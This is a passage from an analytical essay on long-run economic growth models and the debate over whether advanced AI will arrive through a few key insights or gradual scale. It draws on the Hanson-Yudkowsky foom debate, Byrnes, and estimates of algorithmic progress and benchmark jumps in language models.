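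In Kremer's account, Newcomen's engine was one of very many useful ideas. This supports the gradual-growth argument's claim that nobody has to wait for a key invention, but not its claim that existing technology is enough, because the loop stops if people stop having new ideas. Kremer also thinks research may have become more productive around 1800, or a group of related inventions may have come together. He found no clear break at that point in the full data, but he could find one when he left out the years after 1960.

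His best evidence for the loop comes from comparing isolated regions, so it does not depend on the shape of the growth curve. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut several regions off from one another. By 1500 the largest region, the Old World, had the most advanced technology and about 4.85 people per square kilometre. The Americas came next with 0.36, then mainland Australia with 0.026. Tasmania, the smallest region, lacked even the boomerang. If size made no difference, the chance that four regions would rank in order of size would be 1 in 24. The densities are far from an exact match to his equation, which implies only 0.056 for the Americas. The comparison is also weak evidence on whether growth was smooth, because a large region would probably be first to make a rare key invention too.

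### Testing for one smooth acceleration

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more general equation to estimates of world output:

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

In this equation Y is world output, s is a constant unrelated to Hanson's s, and δ covers steady gains or losses from other causes. B measures how strongly growth depends on the economy's size. Growth accelerates as the economy gets larger if B is above 0, and has no tendency to speed up if B is 0. Roodman's preferred estimate is 0.55, so doubling output raises the first term by about 46%. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite within a finite time, and the median year for this is 2047.

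Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model omits something that will eventually matter, such as limited natural resources, and that growth is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries. When he added resource depletion to a related model, output collapsed instead.

Because his model includes random shocks, he can check whether the Industrial Revolution was simply a run of good luck in a steady acceleration. Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, which is a good fit. But output was increasingly high compared with the predictions in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has been increasingly low since 1960. Something besides the size of the economy seems to have helped growth in the nineteenth century. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020)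 reports that the Industrial Revolution looks almost perfectly on trend in a very crude graph, but takes no considered view. The group adds that a real departure from the trend would suggest that new technologies can sometimes change world growth by themselves. It might equally suggest that new laws or new ways of sharing knowledge can.

Kurzweil also draws one smooth curve, but he builds it from a succession of technologies. In his best-known example, the computing power a dollar buys has grown through five of them: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. On this view, new principles are necessary but routine, so steam would be one stage in a long series rather than the start of an era. However, the next technology may not arrive on time, as the long stall in mill engines after 1800 shows.

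### Guesses, few cases and a growth rate that stopped rising

All of these models depend on growth rates from thousands of years ago, which nobody knows. Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reviewed the data and found very little evidence that growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since farming began. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Estimates for better-documented times also vary widely. Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* (2015) notes that serious estimates differ by a factor of three for the Roman Empire under Augustus and by a factor of twenty for the Americas in 1492. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled many of the figures Kremer used, admitted half-jokingly in a passage quoted by Open Philanthropy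 that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

Small errors in the population estimates can reverse the conclusion that growth sped up. Kremer's figures imply that population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and about every 1,130 years from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million instead of 170 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, which means growth slowed.

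Garfinkel agrees that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but thinks a one-off transition explains this at least as well as a long acceleration. The poor data are no reason to prefer Hanson's modes either, since his doubling time for farming comes largely from the same population estimates. In a reply to Garfinkel, one reader accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but still prefers continuous acceleration. A model with three separate growth rates has more numbers to adjust and so should fit better, but it fits very badly after 1500, when the data are more reliable. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration, which seems fair.

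Hanson's extrapolation also relies on only two transitions, or three if we count the growth of animal brains before there was any economy. From two speed-ups, of 60 and 250 times, we can infer very little about the size of the next one, or whether there will be one. His dates are no more certain. In the version he prefers, a new mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996 if industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming. By December 2000 Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

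Continuous acceleration also does not fit more recent growth. Kremer's rule implies that a population of about eight billion should be growing by more than 4% a year, but it is growing by about 1%. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, without much sign of speeding up. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts rather than by a constant percentage. A gain of 2 points a year is 2% growth at a level of 100 but only 1% at a level of 200.

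Kremer's explanation is that people in rich countries have fewer children. Ideas still make people richer, but they no longer lead to many more people who can have ideas. For the old acceleration to resume, something would have to replace those additional people, and the obvious replacement is a machine that can do research. So although Kremer's model has the least need for a key invention to explain past growth, it may need one for growth to accelerate again.

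## The dispute over whether advanced AI needs a few key insights or many small ones

Building a machine that can do research might take one or two deep ideas or thousands of ordinary ones. In late 2008 Robin Hanson debated this in a series of blog posts with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expected AI to improve itself very suddenly. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" means that sudden improvement. Much of the dispute is about what Hanson calls lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones.

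### Engelbart's head start

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. It plans to keep them to itself and use them only to make better tools, until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, linked documents, video conferencing and email. Engelbart understood what computer tools would look like long before most people did, and his team used its own tools to make better ones. But the team never became dramatically productive. It lost most of its funding in the early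 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time and seen a modern computer.

Hanson's argument goes roughly like this:

1. A tool needs thousands of small insights to work well, in addition to a few key ones.
2. The small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool.
3. So a small team with the key insights will not get far ahead of everyone else, as Engelbart's team did not.
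4. An AI that improves itself is a set of tools for making tools, and there is no good reason to treat it as an exception.
5. So advanced AI will probably need many small insights from many people.

The history of power looms and rayon plants fits the first premise. Engelbart's failure supports the third premise less strongly, because small insights were not all he lacked. Few people could afford a computer in 1968, so his ideas may have come too early, as Leonardo da Vinci's did. He also ran out of money.

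Engelbart's tools also improved only part of his team's work. Suppose a team spends a fifth of its time writing and sharing documents, and the rest thinking and building. Software that made the documents appear instantly would speed the team up by 25%, and improving it further would add nothing. A machine that did the thinking would not have this limit. Yudkowsky proposed that how far ahead a competitor can get also depends on "recursivity", meaning how quickly its output becomes an input to its own further progress. He thought this partly explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. If he is right, the argument fails at premise 4.

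### From apes to humans

Human brains were Yudkowsky's main counterexample to Hanson. His argument can be written as follows:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design, and their lines separated only about six or seven million years ago, which is a short time for evolution.
2. Humans can do science and build spacecraft, and chimpanzees can't.
3. So fairly small changes to the design of a mind can have very large effects on what it can do.
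4. AI designers could probably find changes like these too.
5. So a few insights might take AI from unimpressive to far beyond human ability.

Human brains, however, are also about three times as large as chimpanzee brains. If size made most of the difference between the two species, that difference is a threshold effect, which supports people who expect to reach advanced AI with bigger computers. Hanson reads the research on human origins similarly. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he says that language and culture seem to have come from several modest improvements to the brain, without a clear difference in its architecture. He adds that evidence of an important difference in architecture could change his mind.

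This reading weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it may seem to, because premise 3 requires only that the changes were small and their effects large. It does undermine the idea that someone has to think of something clever, since making a brain three times larger is hardly an insight.

Another difficulty is that premise 2 compares whole societies, and nobody could build a spacecraft alone. People with modern brains hunted and gathered for most of their history, and the isolated Tasmanians, who had the same kind of brain, had much simpler technology than people in the Old World. We may differ from chimpanzees largely in our ability to learn from one another, especially through language.

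A small improvement in that ability could have a large effect. Suppose that each generation of apes discovers ten new tricks and passes on 90% of what it knows. The stock of tricks settles at 100, where the apes forget ten tricks per generation and discover ten. If they pass on 99%, it settles at 1,000. Now suppose that every hundred known tricks also lead to two more discoveries in each generation. For apes that pass on 90%, the stock still levels off, at 125 tricks. Apes that pass on 99% lose 1% per generation and gain more than 2%, so their stock grows without limit. This is also a threshold effect, and a slightly better memory or a slightly richer set of calls could easily produce it.

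But the stock in this example grows slowly, in the long run doubling about every seventy generations, or nearly two thousand years. The human takeover was fast for evolution but would be extremely slow for a software company. AI developers also can't repeat the whole gain, since a language model trained on human writing starts with much of what people have already worked out. They might get a smaller gain if every copy of a system could learn whatever one copy had learned.

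Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that evolution favoured apes that survived and had offspring, and being able to design an aircraft helped with neither. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology may therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers test their systems for usefulness, so they would tend to find such changes one at a time. This fits AI Impacts' finding that the measures closest to a product's purpose improved more smoothly than the others.

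The objection is good but not decisive. Developers mostly train a language model to predict text or pass particular tests and hope that wider abilities will follow, so some of those abilities may be as unplanned as ours were. But developers notice useful abilities when they appear and spend money on improving them, whereas evolution could not select for skill at passing on technology before there was any technology worth passing on.

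### What citations can show

Hanson later proposed using citations to measure lumpiness. If AI progress came in unusually large steps, a few AI papers should receive an unusually large share of the field's citations. He told AI Impacts that citations are about equally lumpy in every field, and that the most-cited papers have a relatively small share of the total. He accepts that the Go-playing program AlphaGo was a lump, but thinks computing has had lumps of that size for seventy years.

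The claim that fields are alike has some support. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. They found that one bell-shaped curve, with a variance of 1.3, fitted the logarithm of this ratio fairly well in all 14 fields they studied, from mathematics to tropical medicine. Cybernetics, the field in the data closest to AI, also had a variance of 1.3, though the sample was only 704 papers from 1999.

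In *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011) tested the claim on 184 fields. If all fields were alike, about 10% of the papers in each should be among the top 10% overall. They expected about 13 fields to fall below 9% or above 11% by chance, but found 55. Crystallography had 7% and the study of paper and wood had 14%. When they left out uncited papers, as Radicchi and colleagues had done, only 23 of 176 fields were outside the range, with 14 expected. Fields are therefore similar but not identical, and less similar when many of their papers go uncited.

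Even if AI is a typical field, its citations are spread quite unevenly across papers. On the curve with a variance of 1.3, the top 10% of papers receive about 44% of the citations. The top 1% receive about 12%, nearly as much as the bottom half. People who expect advanced AI to need a few key insights could therefore cite the same numbers.

Citations may also understate how much ideas differ in value. A paper that matters a hundred times as much as another may get only ten times as many citations, since authors need to cite it only once however much they rely on it. If value rises with the square of citations in this way, the top 1% of papers account for about 48% of the value instead of 12%. Hanson grants that fields might differ in lumpiness in some more fundamental way that citations don't show. Companies also keep some of their most valuable research secret, so nobody can cite it.

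How much this affects the pace of progress depends on the number of papers. Suppose a field publishes a thousand papers a year, each an independent draw from the curve. If a paper's value is proportional to its citations, total progress typically varies by only about 5% from year to year. If value rises with the square of citations, it varies by about 42%. We can't determine from the citation data which assumption is closer to the truth, and that matters more than whether AI is lumpier than crystallography.

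Hanson cares about lumpiness mainly because it affects how much warning people would get. Suppose advanced AI is on average two hundred years away. If it needs one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of getting it within ten years is about 5%. If it needs a hundred steps of about two years each, the total will probably be within a few decades of two hundred years, and the chance of finishing in ten is practically zero. This reasoning works only if we know roughly how many steps remain. In 2019 Hanson thought AI was probably at least a century away, and it is hard to see how citation data could have supported that estimate.

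### Whether a useful version comes first

Yudkowsky argued about similar questions with Christiano in 2021. Christiano's argument is mostly about economic incentives. If a technology is worth trillions of dollars when it works well, a somewhat worse version should still be worth a great deal, so someone will probably build and sell that version first. He therefore expects AI to transform the economy at a fast but manageable rate before it does so at an extreme one. He has forecast that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, which everyone would notice.

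Yudkowsky replied that early versions of an important technology often work too poorly to earn anything. The longest flight the Wright brothers' aircraft made on its first day in 1903 lasted less than a minute. The aircraft had no visible effect on the economy, and people who waited for such an effect before taking aviation seriously would have waited for years. He thought AI could similarly have very little effect before having an enormous one.

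The history of flight doesn't fit Yudkowsky's conclusion very well. Sixteen years passed between the Wright brothers' first flight and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. In those years people made many small improvements, and armies bought large numbers of aircraft that were worse than later ones. The example shows that the first device to use a new principle may be commercially worthless, but his argument for a sudden intelligence explosion also requires the step from worthless to world-changing to be short. His example of a nuclear chain reaction fits that requirement better.

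Christiano's reading of history has a different problem, since buyers compare a new product with what they already have. In the earlier example, none of the thousand mine owners wanted a pump in year nine, although it was only 2% worse than the one they all wanted in year ten. A slightly weaker version can therefore earn nothing. The useful earlier product may also belong to another line of technology. Ocean liners made money crossing the Atlantic long before aircraft could, but improving liners would not have produced an aircraft.

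It is easy to find a weaker version of almost any invention after the event, just as it is easy to find a smooth trend. Christiano's forecast about world output avoids this problem because it predicts which of two doublings will come first. His historical argument is harder to test, and so is Yudkowsky's, as long as he can pick whichever inventions surprised people.

Christiano thinks AI differs from early flight because very few people were working on aircraft in 1903, and they had little money, whereas thousands of researchers and billions of dollars go into AI. Google DeepMind's researchers make the same point about effort, with the same thin historical support.

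### Byrnes and the undiscovered learning method

The money spent on language models might be going into the wrong kind of system. Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", which nobody has yet found. His evidence that this core exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about 100 million similar units, and he thinks it runs more or less one general learning method that starts out knowing nothing. Humans invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design.

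Byrnes thinks advanced AI is probably 5 to 25 years away and will arrive with very little warning, whereas most other researchers who expect language models to fall short would conclude that it is a long way off and will arrive gradually. Once the new method can do anything that looks impressive next to a language model, he expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further work to become far better than people at practically everything, compared with millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*. He expects that work to take two years at most. He also guesses that training a system with human-level ability would take about one gaming graphics card rather than a data centre.

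He explains the missing warning by contrasting how two kinds of AI learn. Language models imitate human writing, which gives them impressive abilities early but, he thinks, also limits them to roughly what people already know. A system that learned more as a brain does would have to work everything out for itself, so for a long time language models would do better at everything it could do. By the time it overtook them, most of the hard work would be finished. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and other board games by playing against itself. He says that reaching the level of a skilled person was difficult, but going far beyond any person took little extra work.

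Byrnes also answers the objection that someone would already have found such a method. He admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made, but gives exceptions such as wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also points out that a proof can be short and still take a very long time to find. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

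The cortex is good evidence that some learning method can do what people do, but much weaker evidence that the method is simple. Byrnes notes that the brain's design has to fit in the human genome, but the genome holds roughly 750 megabytes, enough for nearly twenty million lines of code. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, but even a small fraction of it would leave room for a very complicated design. The existence of the cortex also doesn't show how long it will take to find the method. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for more than a century without agreeing on how it works.

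Critics mostly dispute the claim that so little work would remain. They argue that an early version of the new method would probably waste a lot of computing power, so it would first become useful in a huge data centre, perhaps years before it could run on one graphics card. Developers might also combine it with language models, in which case it would add to existing systems gradually. And a method that is simple to describe may still take years to get right. About thirty pages could explain the core of a modern language model, but it took many researchers a long time to build one that worked well.

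A related reply is that evolution works by small changes, each of which must be useful or at least harmless. If evolution built the brain's learning method that way, engineers should also get some benefit from each part as they discover it. This doesn't quite follow. Watt's steam engine came after Newcomen's simpler one, which also worked, but someone who copied a finished Watt engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. People who copy the brain may face the same problem, because they are not repeating its evolution.

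These replies make a change within two years look less likely but don't rule it out. Byrnes asks what would slow the last stage down if size, speed and the number of copies are all easy to increase. The best answer is probably the efficiency of the method itself, which engineers usually improve in many steps, but nobody can measure that efficiency until someone finds the method.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that language models are not enough and still expects little delay. It uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that if something has lasted for a years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

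a / (a + t)

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026. By this rule, there is an even chance of another advance as important within nine years, and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. The essay adds that laboratories already have the computers to scale up a new method quickly, and that new methods have usually let an existing trend continue.

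The rule does show that needing a breakthrough does not necessarily mean a long wait. But it also gives a 25% chance that the next advance like the transformer takes more than 27 years, and the next one like deep learning more than 48, and each estimate rests on a single waiting time. The essay argues that growing numbers of researchers should shorten the wait. That is plausible, but a new method also has to be the right one.

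### Three questions inside the dispute

People on both sides often shift between three claims: that AI needs a new insight, that the insight would have a very large effect, and that only one group would have it. The four main writers accept different combinations of these claims.

| | Is a new insight needed? | How large would its effect be? | Would one group hold it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Many, most of them small | Usually small | Probably not |
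| Yudkowsky | Perhaps only a few | Possibly enormous | Quite possibly |
| Christiano | Perhaps | Spread out by weaker versions | Less likely if weaker versions are in wide use |
| Byrnes | Yes, a different way of learning | Enormous | Many could build it, but the first might still dominate |

A new insight can have little effect, like the new principle in the pump example, or an enormous effect without giving any one group control. Hanson thinks farming and industry produced much less inequality than the origin of life did, when one form of life apparently eliminated all the others. He thinks this is mainly because information leaked much more easily between farmers and between manufacturers.

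One group can also pull ahead without any new insight, as the builders of the *Great Eastern* did by making a much bigger ship. If AI needs only more computing power, the richest laboratory may be the only one that can afford enough. So people who expect gradual progress can't assume that many groups will share the results. In the 2008 debate Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead, and only one was whether quality depends on a few crucial choices. Others included differences in resources, how easily information leaks, and whether firms need supplies from one another.

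The value of a lead depends on how fast the field progresses as well as how fast information leaks. Suppose rivals copy every advance after six months. If the best product doubles in quality every two years, the leader is about 19% ahead. If it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times ahead with the same six-month delay. This is why Byrnes can think both that tens of thousands of groups would be able to build the new kind of AI and that the first such system might overpower all the others.

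Even if AI is built from many people's small insights, one system could end up doing most of the work. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), by Hanson, discusses the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that firms will supply AI as many separate, narrow services. Critics reply that one system trained on a whole job tends to do better than a collection of parts, and that many tasks don't divide neatly. Hanson compares these critics to Karl Marx, who expected a single monopolist in each industry. He thinks firms stay smaller than that because it is often cheaper to buy something from a specialist than to make it. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how much its tasks have in common, which we can't learn by counting the insights behind it.

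## Whether recent AI progress came from new ideas or from scale

For language models, researchers can get a better idea of how much each improvement contributed by estimating how much computation it saved. Counting the insights behind AI doesn't measure their individual contributions.

### Dividing progress between computation and methods

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in a huge amount of text and adjusting it when it is wrong. More computation lets them train a larger model on more text, while algorithmic progress lets them reach the same quality with less computation. Halving the computation needed has the same effect as doubling the computation available, so researchers multiply the two kinds of growth to get "effective compute". For example, a laboratory with 100 times the computation and methods 10 times as efficient can do what would have taken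 1,000 times the computation with its old methods.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, made the first large estimate of this kind for language models, using results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a formula that fits modern models well:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the amount of text. E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make each parameter and each word of text count for more by a fixed percentage each year. They estimated that the computation needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and Google DeepMind's researchers cite this estimate.

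Extrapolating a similar rate, they estimated that better methods increased effective compute about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while actual computation grew about a million-fold. Together, these gains doubled effective compute about 34 times, with 20 of the doublings coming from computation. When they instead divided up the improvement in the models' predictions, computation and data accounted for 60 to 95% of it.

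The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is probably the clearest new principle in recent AI. The leading earlier design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. A transformer can compare words directly, however far apart they are. Ho and colleagues estimated that it needed about one-seventh as much computation as the LSTM to reach the same loss, though their data fit a reduction of anywhere from 3-fold to 46-fold. At one halving of the required computation every 8.4 months, a 7-fold reduction is about two years of progress. That is a trend jump, but well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a "substantial" one.

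The transformer may not have changed the growth rate either. Efficiency seemed to improve much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but when Ho and colleagues split the period at another year, the difference was usually small.

All these figures are very uncertain. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, collects estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Ho's own 2024 estimate assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has shown that correcting this assumption could make estimated progress as much as nine times slower, an objection Ho calls potentially devastating. Ho's best guess for all training is now a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

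Ho is suspicious of his own guess that methods become ten times as efficient each year. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, so at that rate DeepSeek's methods should be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both models are transformers, and their designs don't look very different.

### Replacing the parts one at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one part at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The parts included the function each artificial neuron applies, the method for representing word order, the method for rescaling the model's internal numbers, and the rule for adjusting the model during training.

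Most of these changes saved less than half the computation. Together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, so some of the improvements presumably solved the same problems. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other research for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and a design that uses only part of the model for each word. This brought the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

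They found most of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

where C is computation and 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the computation therefore removes about 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's.

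Because of this small difference, the transformer's advantage grows as the target loss falls. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to get the avoidable loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to get it down to 2.5. According to the fitted curves, going from the easier target to the harder one takes about 27 times the computation with a transformer and almost 100 times with an LSTM.

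Gundlach and colleagues also built an older-style transformer by undoing four improvements made since 2017. Its scaling exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's. So the later improvements made transformers more efficient by roughly the same factor at every size tested, while the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size.

Another gain that grows with size came from correcting an earlier rule for dividing computation between model size and training text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended that developers with more computation use most of it to make models larger. With 100 times the computation, their rule gives a model about 29 times as large, trained on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each in this case, and demonstrated it with a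 model named Chinchilla. The two rules give similar results for small models, but the older one wastes more computation as models grow.

Extending the curves to the computation used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at a total gain of 3,360-fold:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 8.5 |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7 times | 1.9 |
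| Other improvements they included | 2.6 times | 1.4 |

Measured in doublings, the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, and the transformer and the better balance together account for 88%. If this is right, two large changes contributed far more to algorithmic progress than all the small ones combined, the opposite of what Hollander found in DuPont's rayon plants.

The exact numbers are unreliable. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the extrapolation spans about five powers of ten. Gundlach and colleagues report that varying the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% gives totals from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also do better if researchers tuned them for large sizes as carefully as they have tuned transformers.

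The result also conflicts with the 2024 estimate, which gives the transformer a gain of about 7, not 352, at almost the same scale. This may be partly because Ho and colleagues' formula applies the same percentage reduction in loss to all transformers. If the advantage grows with size, some of it would appear in their results as general yearly progress.

### Why the credit depends on the order

When a new method's advantage grows with scale, it is hard to tell how much progress came from the idea and how much from added computation. For example, a laboratory might adopt a design that is 10 times as efficient as the old one in small models and 1,000 times as efficient in large ones, while increasing its computation a million-fold. Matching the result with the old design would take a billion times the original computation.

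If the laboratory changes the design first, the new design contributes a factor of 10 and the extra computation contributes a factor of 100 million. Measured in powers of ten, the design gets one-ninth of the credit. If the laboratory adds the computation first, the computation contributes a factor of a million and the design contributes a factor of 1,000, so the design gets a third of the credit. The laboratory ends up with the same system either way. Ho and colleagues averaged over the possible orders when they broke down the models' predictions, which is a fair way to divide the credit but not the only one.

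Such a method can also make a single invention look like steady progress. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with computation, and the computation used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so the advantage has grown every year, even when nobody improved the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that trains larger and larger transformers, each of which uses only part of the model for each word. The laboratory's methods improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

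A transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM of the same quality grows as the transformer gets larger, whereas building more steam engines did not make each engine more economical compared with a horse. The benefit came from the transformer and the extra computation together, as it did from the power loom and its later improvements. We can't tell from this whether another invention of that kind is necessary.

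### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress is better training text. Ho and colleagues' formula can't separate better text from better methods, because either can help a model learn more from each word.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment to separate the effect of training text from that of model-building recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models with different combinations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. The newest text made training 12 times as efficient as the oldest, while the newest recipe made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers had trained a program to pick out useful pages.

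These gains come mostly from careful work rather than from a new principle. But Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Their models were small, and they think many new methods are valuable mainly because they make very large training runs possible, since training at that scale tends to fail in ways that never appear in small experiments. They also suspect that carefully chosen text matters less for a large model, because it can train on a lot of poor text without much harm.

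Some better data also comes from earlier computation. In a technique called distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Ho describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for about 3% of the computation. An efficiency graph would show a gain of more than thirtyfold, but nobody could have trained DistilBERT this way without training the larger model first.

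### The step to reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. The training relied on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many answers and learns from those that score well. Reinforcement learning and transformers were both familiar by then, so it is debatable whether combining them was a new principle. The models also used a lot more computation to run, because they wrote out pages of reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change was worth about ten times the computation in the original training.

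We can measure the step with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, a score of 130. That was the record until September, when o1-preview scored 135.8. (The smaller o1-mini, released the same day, scored 136.6.) Models without the new training had been improving by about 6 points a year, so the calculation AI Impacts uses gives

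(135.8 − 130.0) / 6 = 0.96 years, or 11.5 months

11.5 months − 2.8 months since the old record = a jump of about 9 months

A jump of 9 months is far below the ten-year threshold, but its size depends on which earlier models we include. The records between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose by 3 points a year, which makes the jump 20 months. A version of the index that goes back to December 2021 rose by about 8 points a year before the speedup, which makes the jump 6 months. The score is also uncertain. At 6 points a year, its 90% range of 132.2 to 139.3 would put the jump between 2 and 16 months.

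None of these choices brings the step near ten years. At 6 points a year, a ten-year step would require one model to gain more than 60 points, but the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, was 36 points.

The change in growth rate had a larger effect than the jump. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. After two years at that rate, the record is 16 points higher than it would have been at the old rate. The jump, measured as the gap between the two fitted lines on the day OpenAI released o1-preview, was less than 5 points. Grace also found a jump combined with a change in growth rate in many older technologies.

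### Why progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests the speedup on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checking how well each predicts later results. On three of the measures, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The three measures were the index, a set of mathematics tests, and the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

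The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no speedup. Models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on that kind of work. The other measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easy to use because a computer can check the answers. Progress on tasks without clear right answers may not have sped up as much, or at all. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which could be too little to reveal a change.

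The timing is another reason to think that something other than the new training may have started the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that when analysts fit a line with one bend to the index, the bend comes in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. A forum discussion, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts the bend in METR's figures at February or March and notes that several models without the new training were already on the faster trend.

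But the early date may come partly from the method. The fitted line can bend but not jump, so if the record jumped in September, the best-fitting line may bend earlier to reach the later points. Epoch AI also warns that a real speedup may be more gradual than a single bend suggests.

Another explanation is that reinforcement learning started with a very small share of training computation. If a company uses 1% of its training computation for reinforcement learning and multiplies that share by five each year, the share reaches 25% after two years and cannot be multiplied by five again. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computation. Progress on METR's measure rose from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts on similar grounds that it will slow down in 2026 or 2027. The speedup would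 then be temporary, and the past two years would overstate the lasting effect of reasoning models.

### The same progress on two graphs

On some tests, AI progress in 2026 looked abrupt. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading AI models, at 0.5%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

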